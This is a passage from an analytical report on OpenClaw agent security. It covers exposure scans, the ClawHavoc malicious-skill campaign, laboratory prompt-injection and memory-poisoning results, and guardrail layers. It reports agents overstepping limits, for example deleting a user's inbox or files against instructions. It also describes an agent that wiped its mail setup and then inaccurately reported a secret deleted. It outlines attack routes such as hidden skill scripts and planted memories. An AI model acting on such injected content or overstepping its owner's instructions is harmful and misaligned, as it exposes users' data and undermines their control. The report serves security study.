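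Comparing counts from different dates can mislead. VentureBeat's table lists Maor's March count of half a million instances beside the 15,200 that SecurityScorecard considered exploitable. Dividing the second by the first gives an exploitable share of about 3%, but SecurityScorecard's own figure was 35.4%, which implies a total of about 42,900 instances. Li and colleagues later repeated the half million alongside the smaller counts in their academic study. Cruz also found that a widely circulated map of supposed OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

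### Decoys, repeated addresses and hidden machines

Security researchers set up honeypots, decoys that imitate vulnerable systems to attract attackers. Cruz quotes researchers who put one on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, while more sophisticated ones ignored the model and sent commands straight to the gateway. Companies counting real installations may also include decoys that copy OpenClaw's page title or icon.

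Decoys and misidentified systems can badly distort a count. An older post on DShield, a security monitoring site, reports that Shodan's count of honeypots in one network rose from about 600 addresses to more than 7.5 million within months. The author thought a related jump in the same network was probably a false positive. OpenClaw counts may not contain errors that large, but if one suddenly doubles, it is worth checking whether a few networks caused the increase.

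Scans can also count one installation more than once. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, and Techzine reports 23,505 active control panels among them. Some addresses may have hosted several agents, or one agent that answered on two ports, for instance directly and through a reverse proxy. A server that changes address during a long scan may also be counted twice.

Scans miss many other installations. Home routers normally block connections that nobody inside the home has requested, so an agent on a laptop or home server rarely appears in a scan. When Hunt.io examined a sample of 2,500 exposed addresses, 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies, and only 20 were on internet providers' networks. Because the sample includes only exposed agents, it is little guide to where most agents run. Censys adds that many owners reportedly use Cloudflare Tunnels, which provides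 remote access without opening the machine to the internet, but it knew of no reliable count.

Agents that don't appear in internet scans can still read untrusted web pages and install skills. CyberDesserts points out that closing port 18789 removes an installation from the count without changing what the agent is allowed to do. Closing the port is still worthwhile because it stops strangers from connecting directly. On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded 9,993 addresses probing that port and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Some may have been looking for other software that uses the port, and a probe does not mean that anyone gained access.

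A scanner also can't detect most of what surrounds the agent. An installation with a strict sandbox and a short list of permitted destinations can return the same login page as one with neither. The counts therefore can't show whether a guardrail layer (software added around the agent to restrict or record its actions) prevented an attack, whether an attacker stole a file, or whether an agent deleted one.

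### Default settings and the trend since January

Sources conflict on whether OpenClaw's gateway accepts outside connections by default. Techzine, drawing on SecurityScorecard, reported in February that it accepted connections from every network unless the owner changed the setting. Censys had written days earlier that it listened only on the local machine by default. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* and OpenClaw's current documentation also describe a local-only default. The evidence favours a local-only default that owners or deployment tools overrode on the exposed installations. Some Docker installations may have behaved differently, which could explain SecurityScorecard's account.

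Cruz notes that the first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option to run the gateway without authentication. This probably made new installations safer, although Bitsight found that the number of exposed Moltbot instances was still rising after the project changed its name again.

CyberDesserts argues that exposure then fell by 53%, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 at the end of March, and credits security warnings and safer configurations. But the first number comes from SecurityScorecard and the second from Censys, so the difference may reflect their methods. Censys's own counts were 21,639 in January, 63,070 in March and more than 54,000 in October. Maor's figure of half a million is far higher than any of these. The Censys searches used different definitions, but their counts suggest a large rise followed by little change, or perhaps a modest fall.

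Across 44 AI products, nearly 268,000 systems were exposed in October, up from about 164,000 nine months earlier, according to ClawBeat's summary. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that neither published flaws nor hacking campaigns had much reduced the exposure of important systems. If many more people now run OpenClaw, a steady total could still mean that a smaller share of owners expose their agents. Scans can't show whether this has happened, because they miss the installations they can't reach.

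## Reports of real attacks and accidents

Evidence of harm has to come from people who lost data, analysed malware or recovered stolen files, because internet scans can only show which agents strangers can reach. The best-documented attack on OpenClaw users is a campaign of malicious skills in early 2026, and the best-documented accident is a partly deleted inbox. Much less is known about how many people such incidents have harmed.

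### The ClawHavoc campaign

In an audit dated 1 February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. Koi found 111 skills presented as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 34 as bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's installer, often with a small spelling mistake. The skills' instructions looked professional. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, says they were often at least 500 lines long. They included a "Prerequisites" section that told the reader to install a helper program before using the skill.

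On Windows, the helper was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot easily scan. Mac users had to paste in a terminal command that downloaded a program from the attackers' server. Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, login keys for other computers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

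Antiy CERT points out that the owner ran the malware by hand, so this trick needed no flaw in OpenClaw and did not rely on the agent to download anything. A sandbox around the agent does not protect an owner who pastes the command into their own terminal, though it might have helped if the agent had followed the instructions itself.

A few skills attacked through the agent. Koi found two working Polymarket tools with a hidden line that gave the attacker live control of the computer whenever someone searched for a market. A supposed weather tool sent OpenClaw's file of service keys to an outside address. Most of the skills in Koi's data relied on deceiving the owner, although *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the whole campaign as skills directing agents to find and send credentials.

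### Why the counts run from 341 to 1,184

Antiy CERT reported the highest count, finding 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts in ClawHub's upload history up to 5 February. This history included packages that ClawHub had already removed, whereas Koi counted the skills available when it ran its audit.

Antiy CERT also seems to have counted some skills more than once. It attributes 677 packages to an account called hightower6eu, but its timeline shows the account releasing 354 skills on 31 January, the main day of the campaign. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, later also found 354 malicious skills from this account. They found 198 from the second-largest account, for which Antiy CERT counted 390 packages. Both package counts are nearly double the skill counts, probably because Antiy CERT counted each version separately. The 1,184 packages may therefore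 contain closer to 600 distinct skills. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* both repeat the figure as 1,184 skills.

Other counts depend on the date and on what the researchers were looking for. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, had identified 314 malicious skills from hightower6eu alone by 2 February and was still finding more. Paubox reports that the researcher Paul McCarty counted 386, and Antiy CERT gives the same number for all uploads by seven attackers on 31 January. Koi raised its total to 824 on 16 February, when the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

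Percentages are even easier to misread. Koi's two counts amount to 12% and then 8% of the registry. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first weeks were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that attackers planted more than 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry", which implies a registry of about 4,000 skills. Koi counted a similar number in a registry more than twice that size.

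Some widely quoted figures also combine malicious skills with carelessly written ones. Zhao and colleagues note that the security company Snyk found at least one security issue in 1,467 of 3,984 skills, but confirmed malicious content in only 76. *Technical Report* (2026) also gives 76, counting each skill once however many versions it has. This is a minimum, because the researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged.

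Academic researchers later scanned much larger collections. Zhao and colleagues ran their own scanner over 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April, and it flagged 2,473. After running these in isolated environments and reviewing them by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of the collection. Two accounts had published 88% of the 627. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also concluded that they came from a few large campaigns. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 from seven registries.

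The totals mostly reflect a few attackers uploading nearly the same thing many times, so I would treat ClawHavoc as one large, well-confirmed campaign. The totals also don't show how many people ran the malware. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages with 14,285 downloads in total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated download counts to make their skills rank higher. The main attack also worked only if the person who downloaded a skill followed its false instructions.

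### Removals and scanning

ClawHub's operators removed many of the skills by hand in early February. Steinberger also added a reporting button, and the registry automatically hid any skill that three different users reported. Antiy CERT called these measures necessary but far from sufficient. The 60 packages with 14,285 downloads were still available when Antiy CERT published its report.

By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed were still identifiable on ClawHub, and all 23 carried a warning label. This is good evidence that the cleanup eventually worked against known campaigns, but the timing is unclear. Antiy CERT wrote in February that most of the malicious skills were already gone, yet hundreds of them appear in the April collection. It may have included archived copies, or the operators may have hidden skills from search without deleting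 them.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported another group of malicious skills in June, including two that installed data-stealing malware on Macs. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already had security checks.

ClawHub now shows results from three scanners. One uses a language model, one analyses the skill's files without running them, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the scanners' results for the 61,990 skills that all three had covered by June. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three agreed on only 446 of those. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and just one malicious. With warnings on more than a third of these skills, owners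 will have trouble knowing which warnings to take seriously.

Xiong and Zhang also had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and the file analysis 22%. The reviewers flagged any clear concern that deserved a human check, not only malware, so VirusTotal's 25% is not its detection rate for malware. The 180 skills were drawn from only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to the registry's records.

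One reason for the disagreement is that a skill's instructions and code can each look harmless alone. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation skill, taken from a public collection of prompt injection examples, that tells the agent to run a backup script after every edit. The script uploads the presentation to an outside server. An instruction to back up a file and a script that uploads one are both normal, so a scanner has to consider them together to detect the theft.

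Users do little extra checking. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the listings had no stars or comments. The registry had nearly doubled to 65,175 skills in the three months before their June count, which made it harder to review a large share of them.

### Agent credentials in ordinary malware

Criminals can steal an agent's credentials without attacking the agent. In February, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, reported that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's technology chief as saying the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018.

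The malware found OpenClaw's folder through a general search for certain file types and folder names, and had no component designed for OpenClaw. The stolen files included the gateway's access token and the cryptographic keys for the victim's device. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* explains that a thief could use the token to connect to the victim's agent remotely if its port was exposed. An agent that accepted only local connections would have been harder to reach, although the stolen keys could still have been useful.

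One infection by a general-purpose program is weak evidence for Infosecurity Magazine's claim that attackers "appear to be actively hunting" for these secrets. It does show that ordinary malware can pick up an agent's credentials along with everything else on the disk, and the same has probably happened to other owners without anyone noticing. A guardrail layer would have made little difference because it restricts the agent, which played no part in the theft.

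### The claim of 30,000 compromised installations

Digital Watch's *OpenClaw exploits spark a major security alert* reported more than 30,000 compromised OpenClaw installations. AI Productivity later wrote that the security company Flare had put "active compromises above 30,000". The claim comes from a 19 February post by Flare researcher Cheek (2026), *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*.

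By March, that post referred to "over 30,000 exposed instances". The same sentence mentioned confirmed malicious activity, such as the theft of access keys, but did not say how many of the instances it affected. In February, HEAL Security had already described all 30,000 as compromised. Flare may have changed its wording after publication, or early retellings may have merged the two claims.

Cheek does not give a source for the 30,000 figure. It matches the count of exposed instances that Cruz published for Bitsight, so Flare may have used that count or run a similar scan of its own. Either way, it is a count of exposed installations, and I know of no evidence that intruders had entered 30,000 of them.

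Cheek's post also wrongly says that ClawHavoc received the identifier CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to the malicious-link flaw and has nothing to do with fake skills. The post names no victims. Attackers were certainly interested in OpenClaw by then, and some owners probably lost control of their agents, but Flare's figure doesn't establish how many.

DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* also gives ambiguous evidence of hijacked agents, because the traffic a website receives does not show who owns the agent that sent it. DataDome, which blocks unwanted automated traffic, saw OpenClaw servers copying prices from travel and retail sites and trying to take over customer accounts. It calls the agents compromised, but also says that attackers can cheaply start their own OpenClaw servers on rented machines.

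### Attacks on suppliers and other people

Attackers can also tamper with software that a platform depends on. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes an attack on Axios, a widely used programming library. Attackers stole the maintainer's publishing credentials and released a version that installed a remote-control program. This version reached machines running OpenClaw, and a security product detected traces of the malicious code on some of them. The attack could affect any software that used Axios, so it is poor evidence about OpenClaw's own security.

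In other cases, the agent harmed someone other than its owner. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that removed someone from a waiting list. The loss was small, but protections designed around the owner's interests might not prevent it.

Criminals also use agents to carry out attacks. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one such case, reported by the security company Gambit Security. In that case the agents were the attackers, as were the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. A guardrail layer won't stop a criminal who runs the agent, because the criminal can leave the layer out.

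### Accidents without an attacker

The deleted inbox that Ying and colleagues describe belonged to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

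Yue wrote in a post about the accident that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Her screenshot shows the agent running a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Ying and colleagues say it deleted the entire inbox, which seems exaggerated. Some of the messages may have been recoverable from the trash.

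Fortune (2026) covered the accident, and the OECD lists it in a database of AI incidents. Both reports draw on Yue's post, so they add little independent confirmation. Her account is still fairly convincing, because she works on AI safety and published an embarrassing mistake under her own name, with a record of the conversation.

Commercial agents have made similar mistakes. In September, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted about 48,000 working files (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to test fixes on a copy and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the original files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted the originals in under two minutes. It also damaged the project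 history that the developer might have used to restore them. The Reddit post has since disappeared.

In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he had asked it to renumber pages. He recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Keeping backups outside an agent's control is a simple precaution that can make such deletions reversible.

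Two developers also lost files in August when Claude deleted them by mistake. One lost a profile directory that the agent had mistaken for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The other was testing protections against deletion when the agent erased their 700 GB home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the developer to a less capable model, which may have contributed to the mistake.

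These cases suggest that accidental deletion is a problem for both open-source and closed-source agents. They can't show whether OpenClaw or Claude makes such mistakes more often, because nobody has published comparable figures for how many tasks each performs.

Zheng and colleagues give two more OpenClaw examples, one involving old emails and the other database logs. They describe both as real events but don't name a user, date or original report, so I left them out of the table.

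| Case in 2026 | Route to harm | Reported loss | Strength of confirmation | Guardrail layer in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc, January to February | Malicious skills | Unknown; the malware took passwords and wallets | Strong for the malware, weak for the number of victims | Before the large vendors' layers |
| Stolen OpenClaw files, February | Ordinary malware on the owner's computer | One victim's token and keys | One security company | Before the large vendors' layers |
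| Yue's inbox, February | Agent's mistake | More than 200 emails | First-hand account with a screenshot | Before the large vendors' layers |
| Axios library, early 2026 | Poisoned software dependency | Unknown | Traces found by one security product | Unknown |
| Gym waiting list, August | Agent's action against a third party | A place on the list | Press report marked "reportedly" | Unknown |
| Home directory, August (Claude) | Agent's mistake | 700 GB of files | Press report | Anthropic's own safety system; no added layer known |
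| Working files, September (Claude Code) | Agent's mistake | About 48,000 files | One Reddit post, since removed | Unknown |
| Baude's notes, November (Claude) | Agent's mistake | None lasting; he recovered the files | Press report with a named victim | Unknown |

### Which incidents become public

Security companies supplied most of the evidence about attacks, and many of them sell protection against the threats they describe. Koi used its ClawHavoc post to introduce a tool for checking skills, Antiy CERT recommended its company's antivirus product, and Flare ended its post by offering a free trial. Selling protection gives these companies a reason to emphasise large numbers, but they also have the staff and data to find attacks that nobody else is looking for.

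Claims are more credible when outsiders can check them. Koi published the names of all 341 skills and the malware's digital fingerprints. Zhao and colleagues later found the same number of skills for the main account as Antiy CERT reported in its timeline. Flare didn't explain how it reached its figure of 30,000, so readers can't check it the same way.

Accidents become news when the victim is prominent or the loss is dramatic. An alignment director who loses control of her own agent is likely to get coverage, while someone whose agent deletes three unimportant emails may never mention it. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how severe a typical accident is and greatly understate how many there are. Agents may usually ask before deleting anything, but those cases are reported even less often.

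Thefts are also easy to miss, because a person whose passwords appear for sale may never learn whether they came from an agent's folder, a browser or a breached website. Companies may prefer to keep an incident quiet.

The table contains no confirmed case of a web page or email hijacking an ordinary owner's agent through prompt injection. Such attacks may still be rare outside laboratories, perhaps because fake skills are an easier way to steal passwords. But they would be hard to recognise afterwards, because the agent's log would show it using permitted tools on its owner's behalf.

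## Laboratory attacks on platforms without added guardrails

In 2026, several research teams tested how easily an attacker could turn an agent against its owner. They installed OpenClaw and related platforms on test machines, filled them with invented emails and passwords, and attacked them. Their success rates ranged from 1% or less to 100%, largely because they tried different attacks and defined success differently.

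Researchers write a set of attack tasks, each with a goal such as sending a private file to an outside address. They run each task on the test installation and use a rule to decide whether the attack worked. The best rules are based on the state of the machine or the attacker's mailbox afterwards, because agents sometimes report actions they never completed. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that worked.

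The source of the harmful instruction also matters. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, distinguish direct prompt injection, which comes from the person messaging the agent, from indirect injection, which arrives in a web page, email or document. Direct injection tests whether the agent will refuse someone who appears to be its owner, but only indirect injection tests whether a stranger can take control of the agent.

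### The April 2026 evaluation of OpenClaw and its variants

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies had built on it. The team ran OpenClaw with two models, which gave seven combinations of product and model. They wrote 205 attack tasks in 13 categories based on MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that the Texas A&M researchers also used. The categories follow the stages of a break-in, from scouting the target, through stealing credentials and moving to other machines, to destroying data.

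| Platform | Company | Model | Successes out of 205 | Rate | Rate without information gathering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 | 55.1% | 46.3% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | GLM-4.6V | 102 | 49.8% | 41.4% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 41.0% | 30.9% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Not stated | 61 | 29.8% | 19.8% |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24.4% | 14.8% |
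| OpenClaw | OpenClaw Foundation | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Not stated | 33 | 16.1% | 7.4% |

The last column leaves out the 43 reconnaissance and discovery tasks, which mostly involve gathering information about the machine and its network.

QClaw did worst overall. Attackers succeeded in 12 of 14 credential-access tasks (85.7%) and 12 of 15 data-exfiltration tasks (80%), but in only 2 of 15 tasks meant to cause damage. AutoClaw allowed 7 of 10 attempts to gain higher privileges, but only 2 of 15 exfiltration attempts. KimiClaw allowed 8 of 12 attempts to reach other machines and blocked every exfiltration attempt. In five categories, no attack on MaxClaw succeeded.

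Each category has so few tasks that a different result on one of them would move QClaw's credential figure by seven percentage points. Even if the 14 credential tasks were a random sample of such attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 96%.

The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Of OpenClaw's 40 successes with GPT-5.4 mini, 26 came from the two information-gathering categories, so a test with more tasks of that kind would have produced a higher rate on the same software. Removing those two categories cuts OpenClaw's rate with that model by more than half but leaves the seven combinations in the same order, so the ranking depends less on the task mix than the percentages do.

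### What the researchers counted as a success

Many of the tasks directly ask the agent to run a command. Listing the computer's network connections or checking whether the current user has administrator rights counts as a success, though administrators do both every day. One of AutoClaw's successes was printing four short test messages in a row. Others were serious, as when OpenClaw displayed a private login key in full and QClaw planted a key that would let an attacker log in later. The average counts all of these equally, and Wang, Gao and colleagues don't state a general rule for judging success.

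OpenClaw assumes a single trusted operator, and under that assumption an agent that carries out most of these tasks is working as intended. The results matter more for an agent that several people share. They also suggest what an agent might do after a successful prompt injection, but they provide little evidence about how often a web page could inject instructions successfully.

The comparison between products has its own weaknesses. AutoClaw's examples are mostly Windows commands and the others' are for Linux, so the tasks can't have been identical. The team reports more than 1,200 attempts, about one for each task and combination, but a model can answer the same request differently on another try.

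Some of the study's praise is based on counting errors. It groups the 13 categories into stages of the agent's work and describes QClaw's protection as fairly effective when tools run, listing 17 successful attacks in 84 tasks. That figure is MaxClaw's, and QClaw's own category results add up to 47, or 56%. AutoClaw's attack success rate of 23.6% at the same stage leaves out the discovery tasks, and including them raises it to 41.7%. The corrected figures give little reason to think that either platform was stopping actions its model had already accepted.

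### Refusal by the model and blocking by the platform

An attack can fail because the model does not request the harmful action or because the platform does not carry it out. Changing either the model or the platform while keeping the other fixed helps show which one stopped the attack.

On OpenClaw, replacing GPT-5.4 mini with Kimi K2.5 raised the number of successes from 40 to 50, a difference that could be chance. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini blocked all 29 resource-development and exfiltration tasks, which Wang, Gao and colleagues took as a sign that the platform had a relatively complete protection mechanism against them. Five of those tasks succeeded with Kimi K2.5, so the protection had probably come from the model rather than the platform.

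Changing the platform while keeping Kimi K2.5 made a bigger difference, with 50 successes on OpenClaw and 84 on KimiClaw. The researchers attribute this to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive runtime. They may be right, but the two installations could also have differed in network access or permissions. KimiClaw resisted exfiltration better, though this may be partly because its web page rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, which may have stopped some tasks before they reached a model. *CoSec* (2026), which covers newer models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, also reports quite different counts for the same model on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

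*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two contributions more clearly. The researchers connected OpenClaw to working Gmail and Stripe accounts they controlled, with Stripe in test mode. Each attack tried to make the agent do one of 12 harmful things, such as emailing out a passport scan or refunding recent customers. An attack succeeded only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and the researchers checked the result outside the agent, for example by looking for the email at its destination. They tested each model on 88 cases and averaged the results over five runs.

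In some cases the agent received only the harmful request. In others, the team had first planted content in its memory, in the files that describe its owner and rules, or in a skill. One false memory recorded a habit of issuing refunds, so a later request for "the usual refund pass" looked routine.

| Model | Nothing planted | False memory | Altered identity files | Skill with harmful text | Skill with hidden script |
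|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 3.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 98.6% |

The last two columns show the limits of relying on a model to refuse attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never followed an attack written in a skill's instructions. An attack placed in a script that came with the skill succeeded against Claude every time, because OpenClaw ran the script without the model reading it. The success rate was lower with GPT-5.4 because it sometimes opened the script first and refused. Only the platform or the operating system can reliably stop this kind of attack, since a model can't refuse code it hasn't read.

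*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with plug-ins, which run inside the gateway. Malicious plug-ins succeeded in 100% of attempts on every installation without extra hardening, whichever model it used.

The memory results need more caution because Wang, Tu and colleagues planted the false memories by messaging the agent over Telegram, as its owner would. An attacker who can already do that has less need to poison its memory. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *AutoRedClaw* and let their own attacker plant text only in material the agent reads, such as web pages and files. Even with that restriction, between 54.7% and 81.3% of their attacks, depending on the model, got OpenClaw to save a harmful instruction or install a harmful skill.

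A platform can resist attacks better than this without an added guardrail layer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 18.7% on ZeroClaw, a related platform designed with more attention to security. The two completed nearly the same share of their ordinary tasks. But ZeroClaw installed malicious skills more often, in 33.3% of attempts compared with OpenClaw's 23.3%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the overall success rate of attacks on ZeroClaw rose to 63.3%.

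### Whether stronger models lower the rate

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw by placing malicious text in skill files, emails or web pages. The agent worked through a 64-turn conversation and met the attack only after about 45 turns. An attack counted as successful if the agent fully completed the harmful action. Attacks succeeded least often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (40.0%) and most often with GPT-5.1 (75.0%), with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 in between.

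Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action in these tests, while GPT-5.1 did so in at least 60% of the relevant cases. However, Sonnet leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to cause a leak. It checked other sources when a web page contained an order, but didn't catch the same content when it was written as a statement of fact. Training a model to distrust commands from strangers therefore won't help much against attacks that contain no command.

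For every model, the success rate depended on where the attack was placed. Averaged over the five models on OpenClaw, attacks in skill files worked 75.5% of the time, those in emails 60.5% and those on web pages 43.0%. The higher rate for skill files is consistent with how OpenClaw presents skills, as instructions the agent should follow.

A newer or more capable model isn't always safer. Niu and colleagues ran 406 tasks and found a rate of 70% for GPT-5.4, the highest of any model they tested and no better than the older GPT-5.1-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22%. In the tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most willing to carry out a harmful request when nothing had been planted. A model's safety seems to depend more on what its company trained it to resist than on how capable it is.

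Studies disagree about how well injection through web pages works. *ClawGuard* (2026) reports that injection through web pages and local files is already largely ineffective against strongly safety-trained models, even without extra protection, while attacks through skills and connected tool servers still work well. Yet a fifth of the web attacks in *ClawSafety* succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Wei and colleagues refined their attacks repeatedly, which probably explains much of the gap. Li, Hu and colleagues also found that at most 1% of the attacks in two well-known older test sets succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such low rates on old tests mostly show that models have learned to resist familiar attacks.

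All the models named in these results are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the same attacks may well succeed less often now. There is less reason to expect improvement against hidden scripts and malicious plug-ins, unless models start inspecting code before the platform runs it.

### Two weeks of open-ended attacks

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access, then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. This open-ended testing can find failures that the writers of a fixed task list would not think of. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

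One agent refused when a stranger asked for the social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank details and medical information. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own mail setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server.

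Agents also refused several attacks, including a request to help fake an email's sender. The report describes eleven agent failures in detail but only some of the attacks that failed, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how often agents fail. Their study is better evidence of what can go wrong than the percentages are, because a test limited to requesting the social security number would have recorded a successful defence.

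### Why a success rate is not an incident rate

GPT-5.4's attack success rate varied so much between tests that a single percentage means little. It was 1% or less on the two older test sets, 25.0% in *Your Agent, Their Asset* with nothing planted, 70% in the tests by Niu and colleagues, and 80.8% after a false memory was planted. The tests used different attacks and also defined success differently. Niu and colleagues planted fake credentials and counted an attack as successful if one appeared anywhere it shouldn't, including OpenClaw's own log, which an attacker would still have to obtain.

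Researchers may also keep only the attacks that work. Li, Hu and colleagues had a model generate attacks automatically and kept those that succeeded in a trial against OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 attempts, they had kept 20.1% of the attacks meant to plant something and 46.1% of those meant to set off something already planted. In the finished test, 81.3% of the planting attacks and 90.7% of the triggering attacks succeeded against the same model and platform. Some of the discarded attacks were faulty, but most of the increase comes from the selection. Selecting attacks this way is sensible for building a hard test, but the resulting rates are a poor estimate of how often an average attack works.

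Splitting an attack into steps has a similar effect. With GPT-5.4, the first step, planting the harmful instruction, worked 64.7% of the time. The second step, which began with the instruction already in place, worked 44.7% of the time. An attacker starting from a web page needs both steps to work, which would happen about 29% of the time if the two were independent.

Low success rates can also understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, and sending 22 emails costs almost nothing. Xu and Chen list the lack of long-running evaluations among the main gaps in the field. An agent that reads its owner's inbox every day for a year gives attackers far more chances than any of these tests did.

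Estimating the number of incidents from a success rate also requires knowing how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose one web page in 10,000 carried an attack that worked 20% of the time. Against an agent reading 1,000 pages a month, the attack would succeed about once every four years. If one page in 100 carried it, it would succeed about twice a month. These experiments measure how often attacks succeed, but none measures how common such pages are.

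## How the vendors' guardrail layers work

Guardrail layers work outside the model, so they can limit attacks the model has no chance to refuse, such as the hidden scripts in the laboratory tests. Vendors have mainly tried two approaches. OpenShell, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can use, whatever the agent is trying to do. Cisco's DefenseClaw scans skills, prompts and tool calls for signs of an attack. Cisco built it to run on top of OpenShell, so an owner can use both.

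NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026 together with NemoClaw, a package that installs OpenClaw inside OpenShell with ready-made settings. Both are open source. OpenShell can also run other agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, without changes to their code. NemoClaw has since added versions for Hermes Agent and LangChain's Deep Agents.

### Enforcement outside the agent

In its launch post, NVIDIA argued that an agent with full access to a computer should not run its own guardrails, because an attacker who takes over the agent also takes over the guardrails. The IBM researchers who reviewed OpenClaw had a similar concern, since OpenClaw can edit its own settings.

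OpenShell checks an agent's actions in a separate program that the agent cannot change, an approach called out-of-process enforcement. NVIDIA compares this to a web browser, which isolates each tab and treats the code on every page as untrusted. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, a rule enforced this way stays in force when the platform compresses a long conversation, and text on a web page cannot change it.

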